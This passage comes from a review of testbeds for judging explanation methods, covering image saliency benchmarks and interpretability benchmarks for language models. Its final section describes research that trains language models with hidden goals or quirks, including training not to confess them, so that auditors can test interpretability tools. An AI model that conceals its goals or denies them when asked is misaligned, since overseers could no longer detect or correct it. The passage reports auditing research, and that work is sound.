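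The first is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues ran randomization tests. The argument for such tests is that a heatmap can't show what a network learned if it stays the same after the network has lost all of it. Gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps together. CLEVR-XAI gave the opposite result, with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM doing well and Gradient and Grad-CAM doing badly. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomization tests are too far removed from the prediction, and that altering the network produces artefacts.

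Both sets of results can be right, because being sensitive to the weights and locating the relevant object correctly are different properties. Grad-CAM's heatmaps can change completely when the weights change and still be too coarse to fit a small ball. Guided Backpropagation might draw the edges of every object and make them brighter on the relevant one. The edges come from the image and would remain after the weights were randomized, so the heatmaps before and after could look alike. The extra brightness comes from the network and would raise the method's score on CLEVR-XAI.

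The CLEVR-XAI scores show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the trained weights. About 81 percent of the relevance it places on objects falls on the target. In a network with random weights, nothing links the word "cyan" to a cyan ball, so no method could find the target except by chance. The conclusion that Guided Backpropagation is unfaithful is therefore too strong, at least for this network. But its high score doesn't show that the pattern of relevance within the target reflects what the network learned.

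The second conflict is with remove-and-retrain, where Hooker and colleagues found Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation no better than random. Arras and colleagues again suspect that the test is too disconnected from the original network. The shape of the heatmaps may also matter. Scattered pixels on the right object count fully towards mass accuracy, but the results of Song and colleagues suggest that remove-and-retrain penalises scattered heatmaps.

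The third conflict is with *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020), which raises a theoretical objection to LRP and Guided Backpropagation. Each step back through a layer multiplies the relevance values by a matrix. If the matrices contain no negative numbers, as with the LRP rule that did best on CLEVR-XAI, the product of many of them tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Take a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After one step, the starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After four steps, they are (0.5008, 0.4992) and (0.4992, 0.5008), which are almost identical. A heatmap computed this way would hardly depend on the top layers of the network.

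Arras and colleagues found no sign of this convergence in their 12-layer network, where the heatmaps followed the target, and did so more closely when the network was more confident. But this doesn't refute the objection, because LRP's matrices contain the activations from the forward pass, and in a Relation Network the question changes those activations. A heatmap could therefore follow the question even if it didn't depend on which answer it was explaining. In an ordinary classifier, the activations are the same whichever class we ask about, so convergence would give every class the same heatmap.

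To tell the difference, a tester could keep the image and question fixed and compare the heatmaps for two answers, such as "metal" and "rubber". Arras and colleagues explained only the answer the network gave. On the mosaics of photographs, though, LRP separated the classes well in accurate classifiers, so at least some versions of LRP avoid the problem.

### How settings change the ranking

CLEVR-XAI's ranking also depends on each method's settings, which Arras and colleagues tuned on the same simple questions they used for the final scores. This overlap probably inflated the scores very little, because there were almost 40,000 questions. With the same settings, the methods ranked in nearly the same order on the complex questions.

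A greater concern is that the tuning gave some methods more chances to score well than others. For SmoothGrad, the paper lists five noise levels, four numbers of samples, four versions of the formula and ten ways of combining the colour channels, which makes up to 800 settings. For Grad-CAM, the only choice was among three points in the last convolutional layer.

A single setting can change a method's score and rank. Switching Integrated Gradients to the black baseline that its inventors used lowers its mass accuracy from 0.71 to 0.27, which would move it from third to ninth of eleven methods, behind the plain gradient. Changing how Guided Backpropagation treats the layers above the convolutional ones changed its score by about 0.10. Arras and colleagues expect that Gradient×Input would have done better with pixel values centred on zero, because the grey floor would then have had values close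 to zero.

Samek, one of the paper's three authors, also co-invented LRP, which came first in most of the comparisons. This is a reason to check whether LRP's lead depends on choices that favoured it, though it doesn't show that the test is biased. Excitation Backprop, which other researchers developed, is the same as LRP with one particular rule in every layer, and it came second with 0.80. This family of methods therefore doesn't need fine adjustments to LRP to score well, but its score does depend on the rule. The rule that failed here when applied to every layer had worked well for text classifiers, and a mixture of rules that others recommend for image classifiers did no better than the single rule. A user can't assume that the best LRP settings for one kind of network are the best for another.

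How the colour channels are combined changes what mass accuracy measures. For most methods, the best choice was to add the squares of the three channel scores. In the earlier example of a 100-pixel image, with relevance spread evenly within each region, squaring every pixel's score raises mass accuracy from 0.60 to 0.89, and squaring again raises it to 0.99. Rank accuracy stays at 1.00 because the order of the pixels doesn't change. For Gradient, the best setting squared the gradient, then squared the results again and added them across channels, so its score of 0.49 is for the fourth power of the gradient.

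The next table gives each method's rank on different parts of the testbed, with an equals sign marking ties. VarGrad is a version of SmoothGrad that uses the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. The last row gives each column's rank correlation with the first column, where 1 means the same order.

| Method | Simple questions, mass | Simple questions, rank | Complex questions (Unique mask), mass | Large targets, mass | Large targets, rank |
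|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= |
| Excitation Backprop | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1= |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3= | 3 | 5= | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5= | 7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 5= | 3= | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 5= | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| VarGrad | 5= | 7 | 7 | 5= | 5 |
| Gradient | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8= |
| Gradient×Input | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Deconvnet | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
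| Grad-CAM | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 8= |
| Rank correlation | – | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The order of the methods hardly changes between simple and complex questions. It changes more when only large targets count, although the scenes, network and settings are the same. The correlation is still high, at 0.78, mostly because the top two and bottom two methods keep their places. Among the seven in between, it is only 0.08. These seven methods all score between 0.76 and 0.83 on large targets, so small differences determine their order.

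Grad-CAM ranks last largely because of small objects. Its mean rank accuracy on all simple questions is 0.17 and its median is 0.01, so on half of them almost none of its highest-scoring pixels fall on the target. On large targets, its mean is 0.55, the same as Gradient's.

### The same methods on other images and networks

Grad-CAM did far worse than Integrated Gradients on CLEVR-XAI but better on mosaics of photographs. On FunnyBirds, which method did better depended on the network. A user who needs to know which of the four photographs in a mosaic matters can learn little about Grad-CAM from CLEVR-XAI's images of small balls.

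Duan, Li and colleagues studied such changes systematically in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), ranking eight methods in 26 settings. They used six convolutional networks and four sets of photographs of satellite views, food, everyday objects and places. They tested the methods with pixel perturbation, both in the usual order and in reverse. In the reverse order, the lowest-scoring pixels are perturbed first, so a good heatmap should let the network keep working for longer.

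They call two rankings strongly correlated if the rank correlation is above 0.8. For eight methods without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/84,

where d is the difference between a method's places in the two rankings. If one method moves down three places and the three it passes move up one each, Σd² is 12 and ρ is 0.86. If it moves down four, ρ is 0.76. The bar is therefore fairly strict, and rankings that miss it may still have much in common.

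Few of Duan and colleagues' comparisons between rankings were above 0.8: 2 of 18 when they changed only the network, 5 of 18 when they changed only the dataset, and none of 9 between the two orders of removal. Guided Backpropagation ranked third from last on food photographs classified by the network VGG-19, but it did very well for the same architecture on ImageNet. LRP ranked last for one ImageNet network and much higher for two others.

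These changes are probably not just noise. When Duan and colleagues tested the same network at several stages of its training, the order of the methods hardly changed. Some agreement is expected because versions of one network share much of their weights, but a mostly random ranking would not have been so stable. Each network and dataset seems to suit some methods better than others.

One possible cause of the disagreement is the way the test removes pixels. Duan and colleagues repeated four of the settings with ROAD, which fills each gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus some noise. None of the six correlations between the four rankings was above 0.8, so a better filling method did not make the rankings agree.

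Instead of choosing one setting, Duan and colleagues combine all 26. If P is the share of settings in which method A beats method B, they look for scores κ such that

κ_A − κ_B = log(P/(1 − P)).

Eight methods give 28 such equations for eight unknown scores, so the scores can generally fit them only approximately. The table compares the resulting order with CLEVR-XAI's for the seven methods that both studies tested.

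| Method | Place on CLEVR-XAI (mass accuracy) | Place in Duan and colleagues | Score κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1 | 4 | −0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 | 2.07 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3= | 5 | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3= | 6 | −0.97 |
| Gradient | 5 | 3 | −0.05 |
| Gradient×Input | 6 | 1 | 2.32 |
| Deconvnet | 7 | 7 | −3.97 |

The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.16, and it falls to −0.35 without Deconvnet, which comes last in both. CLEVR-XAI's ranking therefore predicts almost nothing about the other except Deconvnet's last place.

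Some of the differences in κ are tiny. If the logarithm is natural, the scores imply that LRP beats Guided Backpropagation in about 51 percent of settings, which is effectively a tie. But they also imply that Gradient×Input beats LRP in about 93 percent, so noise can't explain why LRP ranks above Gradient×Input on CLEVR-XAI.

We can't tell from this disagreement which test is right. Duan and colleagues suggest that Gradient×Input does well because its heatmaps are more stable when the input is perturbed. The test may also favour it by design. The product x_i · ∂f/∂x_i approximates how much the output falls when pixel i is set to zero, so a test that removes pixels by setting them to zero measures nearly the same thing. The networks' responses to damaged photographs may also be unreliable. Duan and colleagues accept that removing pixels introduces a bias and hope that it partly cancels out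 over many settings, but this would happen only if the bias favoured different methods in different settings.

Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers because many attribution methods were designed for convolutional networks. Two larger comparisons include them and seem to disagree. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) measured how much each method's rank changes between pairs of architectures. For most methods, the change between a convolutional network and a transformer was about average, and only LRP and the CAM methods (Grad-CAM and its relatives) changed more. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks and concluded that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers.

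The two findings can be reconciled, because an average distance can still be greater than zero. Duan and colleagues found that rankings already change from one convolutional network to the next, so they can change just as much between a convolutional network and a transformer without the transformer being unusual.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, CAM methods scored highest at placing relevance inside an object's bounding box for convolutional networks and most transformers. They did poorly for transformers with linear attention, which combines information from different patches using less computation. The high scores are the reverse of Grad-CAM's result on CLEVR-XAI, but a coarse heatmap can match a box around a large object much more easily, and agreement with the box measures plausibility.

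### Whether the scores agree with each other

Changing the score can alter a ranking even when the network and images stay the same. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) examined many scores on several image datasets and found low correlations between them. It also checked how consistently each score ranks the methods, using Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Most scores had relatively low values, and no score was the most consistent on every dataset.

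A method that is better on average may therefore be worse for the image that a user wants explained. In an example from Arras and colleagues, Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.99 for a question about a large block, and LRP had 0.94. For a question about a large ball, LRP had 0.98 and Integrated Gradients had 0.80. SmoothGrad fell from 0.75 on the block to 0.03 on the ball, although the network answered both questions correctly with very high confidence.

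*Does Explainability Transfer?* found that faithfulness correlation, a common score based on perturbing the input, barely distinguishes between methods. When methods get similar scores, much of their order is due to chance, which can make rankings unstable. Comparing the scores and their uncertainty is then more informative than comparing ranks.

Testbeds can also give conflicting scores because they treat the sign of relevance differently. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) uses a synthetic network with a known explanation and scores positive and negative contributions separately. Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad did well on positive contributions but had poor precision on negative ones. CLEVR-XAI could not have detected this weakness because it converts all relevance to non-negative values before scoring. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for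 High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) likewise warns that results depend heavily on how testers process the attributions and which network output they explain.

Several researchers have tested the scores themselves, which is known as meta-evaluation. In the paper that extends FunnyBirds to silhouettes and tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four such studies, which they say agree that many widely used scores are unreliable and behave differently from one experiment to the next. They attribute this to the lack of a ground truth, but their own results show that a ground truth is not enough. With the same network and ground truth, LIME ranks last on silhouettes by one score and first by another.

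A ground truth can also favour the method used to check it. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) assigns an importance to every pixel of its synthetic images and takes the close match between these values and LIME's heatmaps as confirmation that the ground truth is correct. The check has some basis, because LIME had done well in a preliminary experiment. But if the ground truth counts as correct because it agrees with LIME, a high score for LIME on these images is not independent evidence that LIME is accurate.

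*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image testbeds with synthetic ground truth and reports a "concerning lack of consensus" about which ways of evaluating explanations work best. The testbeds range from images of 5 × 5 pixels to mosaics of photographs, and most of the papers that introduced them don't analyse earlier testbeds.

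The 16 testbeds in the review use 32 attribution and other explanation methods a total of 126 times, so each method appears in only about four testbeds on average. Two papers may report different best methods only because neither tested the other's. The testbeds also differ in images, networks, settings and scores, so the published results can't show which difference explains a disagreement. A more useful study would run the same methods, with fixed settings, on several testbeds and then change one of these factors at a time.

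### What a pass and a failure are worth

Even if rankings carry over this poorly, testers might still use a testbed to rule methods out. The argument is that a method that fails an easy synthetic case is unlikely to work on harder natural data. Passing shows little, because even a poor method may pass an easy case.

Failing a test is much more informative than passing it when sound methods almost always pass and unsound ones often do too. Suppose a sound method passes with probability 0.95 and an unsound one with probability 0.60, and that we initially think a method is equally likely to be either. A pass raises the probability that the method is sound from 50 to only 61 percent, while a failure lowers it to 11 percent.

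On a harder test, a pass is more informative than a failure. If a sound method passes with probability 0.50 and an unsound one with probability 0.05, a pass raises the probability that a method is sound from 50 to 91 percent, while a failure lowers it only to 34 percent. Which result is more informative therefore depends on how easy the test is for sound methods, and a synthetic test isn't necessarily easy.

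Attribution methods can do poorly on mechanisms that look simple to a person, such as the abrupt colour detectors in AttributionLab. For pertinent negatives in XAI-Units, Gradient×Input did far worse on the hand-set network than on the trained one. A failure on a hand-set network may therefore be weak evidence about the trained network that a user wants to explain.

A sound method can also fail a test, for example because Integrated Gradients was given a poor baseline, Grad-CAM was tested on small objects, or the mask left out background the network uses. Before rejecting a method, the tester has to check that the settings were reasonable, that the mask matches what the network uses, and that the user needs the ability the test measures. If a doctor only wants to know which lung a network relied on, Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps may be good enough.

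Passing a test is stronger evidence for an explanation method when fewer other methods could also pass. A program that only outlines objects could match LRP's score on CLEVR-XAI with the wide mask, but not with the narrow one. Even with the narrow mask, LRP could be giving the same heatmap for different answers, because CLEVR-XAI doesn't test whether the heatmap changes with the answer.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence if they have different weaknesses. In the easy case above, a second pass would raise the probability from 61 to 71 percent if the two results were independent for each kind of method. But a method that finds coloured balls on a grey floor will probably also find coloured cubes there, so a second testbed of the same kind would add much less. A mosaic of photographs or a network with known weights would add more.

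*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* concludes that users should test methods on their own data instead of relying on general benchmarks. It recommends a pilot study with many scores on a few images, followed by a closer comparison of the best methods. Users then don't need results from other data to carry over, but the paper found that most of the scores they would use have low consistency. Users can add a test with a known answer by planting a feature in their own data and training a second network that has to use it, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. The images and architecture then match the intended use, and the result has to carry over only from the planted feature to the natural ones.

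## Testbeds for explanations of language models

Planting a feature also works for language models, but researchers often want a different kind of explanation for them. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find which internal parts of the model produced a prediction and what each part computes.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token, and every layer adds to these vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's vector separately. An explanation may name one of these components, a direction in the space of vectors, or a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that together perform a particular task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network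 trained to express each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set, ideally with one concept per direction.

Here the three criteria apply to the inside of the model. A selective test needs several attributes stored in the same vector, or several components that could have produced the behavior. Control means knowing what the components compute. Realism depends heavily on whether the weights come from ordinary training.

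To test explanations of language models, researchers use interchange interventions, also known as activation patching. They run the model on a base input but replace some of its activations with those from a second input, the source. The model produces these replacement values when it runs on the source, whereas removing pixels from a photograph leaves an artificial grey area, although the model may never have combined the values with the base input's other activations.

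### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the others

A language model's vector for "Paris" may hold the city's country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset for testing whether a method can find the part of the vector that holds just one of these. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The city data has 3,552 cities, six attributes per city and 150 prompt templates in total.

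To test a proposed "continent" feature, the tester gives the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature with its value for Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia", but the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" under the same replacement. The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes as intended. The isolation score is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The disentangle score is the mean of the two.

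The table gives disentangle scores in percent for Llama2-7B on entities (such as cities) left out of training and on prompts left out of training. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which individual neurons to replace, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions. Multi-task DAS is also trained for isolation.

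| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would get a disentangle score of about 50 if the model answered every prompt correctly. It would score close to 0 for cause and 100 for isolation. A sparse autoencoder's 48.6 may therefore come from a feature that works part of the time or from one that has almost no effect, and only the separate cause and isolation scores can show which. Multi-task DAS has an advantage because it trains on the same two quantities that the test measures, though with different entities or prompts.

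Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods they tried had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude. They interpret this as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. But all five methods search only for individual neurons or linear directions at the last token of the entity's name, so the model might keep the attributes apart in some other way.

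### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. High accuracy may mean that the vectors represent the property or that the probe itself has learned the task. To tell these apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

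A linear probe trained to predict 45 parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by 0.1 percentage points.

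Control tasks can also change the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task. If so, the small lead in accuracy is poor evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

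The same explanation reveals a weakness of control tasks. A control task gives each word a fixed random label, and the vectors encode the word, so accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that adds a prompt to the model. The probe reached 74.48 percent accuracy on a control task, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other experiments suggested that it was the most selective.

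A control can instead target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of these controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen successful state above a failed one, so 0.5 is chance.

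### Tracr: compiling a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers can compute, into the weights of a transformer. Because researchers choose the program, they know which algorithm the model follows, which neither RAVEL nor a control task reveals. Hand-set weights offer the same advantage in image networks.

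One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP marks every "x" with a 1, and an attention head then averages these marks over the tokens so far. The model's vectors have 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Tracr gives each variable its own directions, at right angles to those of all other variables, and records them. The ground truth therefore fully specifies what the model computes, which component computes it and where the result goes.

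Tracr models have weights unlike those that ordinary training produces. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero and that none of its features are in superposition. Superposition means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A method could find much of the circuit in a Tracr model just by listing the nonzero weights, which would be useless on a trained model.

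Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the vectors into fewer dimensions. For the program that counts "x", 6 dimensions worked about as well as 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original model. The original gave each possible target position its own dimension, while the compressed model apparently stored the position as a single number. Even this limited training had changed the algorithm, so the compiler's records were no longer an exact ground truth. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

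### InterpBench: training a known circuit

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, each trained by Gupta and colleagues to follow a chosen circuit. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

Before training, they assign each part of the circuit to a component of the new transformer. They then train it with three goals:

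- The transformer should give the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- When they patch a component that belongs to the circuit, the output should change exactly as it does when they patch the matching part of the original program.
- When they patch a component outside the circuit, the output should stay correct.

An older training method has only the first two goals, which Gupta and colleagues show are not enough. A transformer could compute 3x + 2 correctly and respond correctly to every patch inside the circuit while components outside the circuit also affect the output. This happened in the models they trained with the older method. When they added the third goal, those components had little effect. They trained each of the 16 main models until it passed both patching checks on all the validation data.

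The ground truth comes from training and testing, and is less certain than a compiler's. A component outside the circuit can still contribute a constant that patching doesn't reveal. Setting activations to zero, a cruder intervention, did have an effect for some components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

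The weights of these models are much more like those of ordinary networks than the weights of Tracr models are. Gupta and colleagues ran the circuit-finding method ACDC on all three kinds of model and removed everything it rejected. The effect on these models' accuracy was also closer to the effect on ordinary networks than it was for Tracr models. But these models are tiny and each performs one task, whereas a language model performs many.

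On the 16 main models, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits worked out by hand, found little difference. The models' known circuits seem to have settled the comparison, but ACDC's lead could be partly a side effect of how Gupta and colleagues created this ground truth. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and they found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every check. Against this explanation, a gradient-based method that averages over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

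### MIB: ordinary pretrained models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses four ordinary pretrained models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Nobody knows the full circuits these models use for the tasks, so the scores measure whether a proposed circuit behaves like the whole model.

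Each input has a counterfactual partner, for example the same sentence with different names. To test a circuit C, the tester patches everything outside it with activations from the partner. Let m be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the partner's answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the proposed one, f is 6/8 = 0.75.

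A method has to propose circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. The area under the curve of f against circuit size is larger when the circuits do the task well, and the area between that curve and the line f = 1 measures how far they depart from the model. A circuit with f = 1.25 outperforms the model, which improves the first measure but worsens the second.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one model with a known circuit for indirect object identification, in the style of InterpBench. The table compares results on this model with results on two pretrained models for the same task. For the model with the known circuit, it shows AUROC, which measures how well a method distinguishes the circuit's connections from the rest (higher is better). For the pretrained models, it shows the distance from f = 1 (lower is better). Edge attribution patching uses gradients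 to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Information flow routes compares the vectors that components write and read, without intervening on the model.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
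| Edge attribution patching, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations, counterfactual values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The semi-synthetic and natural results differ sharply here. Exact patching is the best method on GPT-2 but worse than random on the known circuit. Information flow routes does reasonably well on the known circuit, but it is hardly better than random on Qwen and worse than random on Gemma and Llama. The rank correlation between the ten methods' results on the known circuit and on GPT-2 is about zero, or about 0.35 if exact patching is excluded.

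Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the uneven results of exact patching. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it measures each connection separately, so it can miss the effect of removing several together. The two kinds of score also measure different things, because a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without containing every connection the model uses, particularly if some are redundant. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the faithfulness score favours methods that patch with counterfactual values, because the test does the same. The known circuit is in a single small model, so the ranking of methods on it may not even hold for other models of that kind.

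The other half of MIB tests whether a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. If the tester replaces the supposed carry with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should become 32. No method reliably produced the expected answer. Replacing the supposed carry at the best single layer in Llama produced it 65 percent of the time, and the results for Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable. In a compiled model, the same failure would count against the method, but here the hypothesis about the model may be wrong.

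SAE features did no better than individual neurons in these tests. When the target was a city's continent in Gemma, DAS averaged 75 percent across layers, neurons 66 and SAE features 64. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods that used non-linear functions to locate variables improved substantially. This may mean that models store some variables non-linearly. It may also repeat the problem with large probes, since a flexible function could construct a variable that the model doesn't use. Testing whether the same methods can also locate an arbitrary variable would help distinguish these possibilities.

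### Synthetic activations for sparse autoencoders

A poor score for an SAE on a real model is hard to diagnose, because nobody has a list of the model's true features. Designers can avoid the language model altogether and generate the activations themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, build each vector as

a = Σ c_i d_i + b,

where the d_i are 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, b is a constant vector, and c_i is zero unless feature i is active. About 34 features are active at a time. Some occur together more often than chance, and some form hierarchies, as when "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

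They trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 learned features, and tested how well each learned feature detected the true feature it matched best. The best type, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while simple supervised classifiers trained on the same vectors averaged 0.974. The true features are therefore easy to read from the vectors, but the SAEs, which get no labels, don't fully separate them.

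Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one after another, reproduced the vectors most accurately but were poor at finding the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions to see why. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions overlapped more, and these SAEs reproduced the vectors better but detected the features worse because they were exploiting the overlap. This experiment would be impossible on a real model, where nobody can change the overlap without changing anything else.

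In this case, synthetic and natural results largely agree. On real language models, too, Matryoshka SAEs do well on practical tests despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on practical tests, and SAEs lag behind supervised classifiers. The ranking of the SAE types was also stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the features' correlations, hierarchy and activation rates. But they assumed that every feature is a straight direction, and they don't know how many features real models have or how strongly these are correlated.

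They argue that an SAE design that fails under such favourable assumptions has little hope on a real model. Whether that is true depends on the other settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of SAE, including Matryoshka, reproduced 67 to 73 percent of the variance yet recovered almost none of the features. These vectors are far more crowded, with 20 active features for 100 dimensions compared with 34 for 768, so the failure may not apply to less crowded ones. The result does show that good reconstruction does not prove that an SAE has found the right features.

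Researchers can also use known features to test the scores they use for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, then added three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one built from the true directions. A score that doesn't rank the perfect SAE above one with shuffled directions doesn't measure whether an SAE has found the features.

### Language models with planted behaviour

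Synthetic vectors contain no behaviour to explain, so researchers also train language models, called model organisms, to have a known quirk or hidden goal. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know the quirk or goal try to discover it with interpretability tools. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. It extends the approach to a collection of models with various hidden behaviours and kinds of training, including training not to confess when asked.

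The ground truth here is the planted behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. If a tool reveals a planted preference for Italian food, the test can confirm that finding, but it can't show whether the tool has correctly identified the components responsible. The rest of the model comes from ordinary pre-training, as with BERT in GECOBench, so it may also have hidden behaviours that nobody planted.

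Training can also make the secret unrealistically easy to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used several training methods to plant the same quirks, and compared models in which a quirk was equally strong. It tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Their success varied substantially with the method used to plant the quirk. A method called "integrated" often produced models that were harder to interpret than the others, but the methods otherwise had no consistent ranking across quirks, tools and model architectures. According to the paper, tests on narrowly fine-tuned models (those given extra training on little besides the quirk) seem to overstate how well interpretability tools work.

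Validating such a testbed therefore requires more than checking that the quirk is present. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends comparing the altered model with the original to check that it has kept its general abilities. It also considers whether the model's written reasoning and activations still look natural. Nearly all the earlier projects it surveys report how often the planted behaviour appears, but few report these other properties.

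*Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. It scores a tool by how much better an agent's predictions are with the tool than without it. When the agent predicts how a model will respond to a changed prompt, the tester can check the prediction by running the model on that prompt. This check works just as well on models without planted behaviours.
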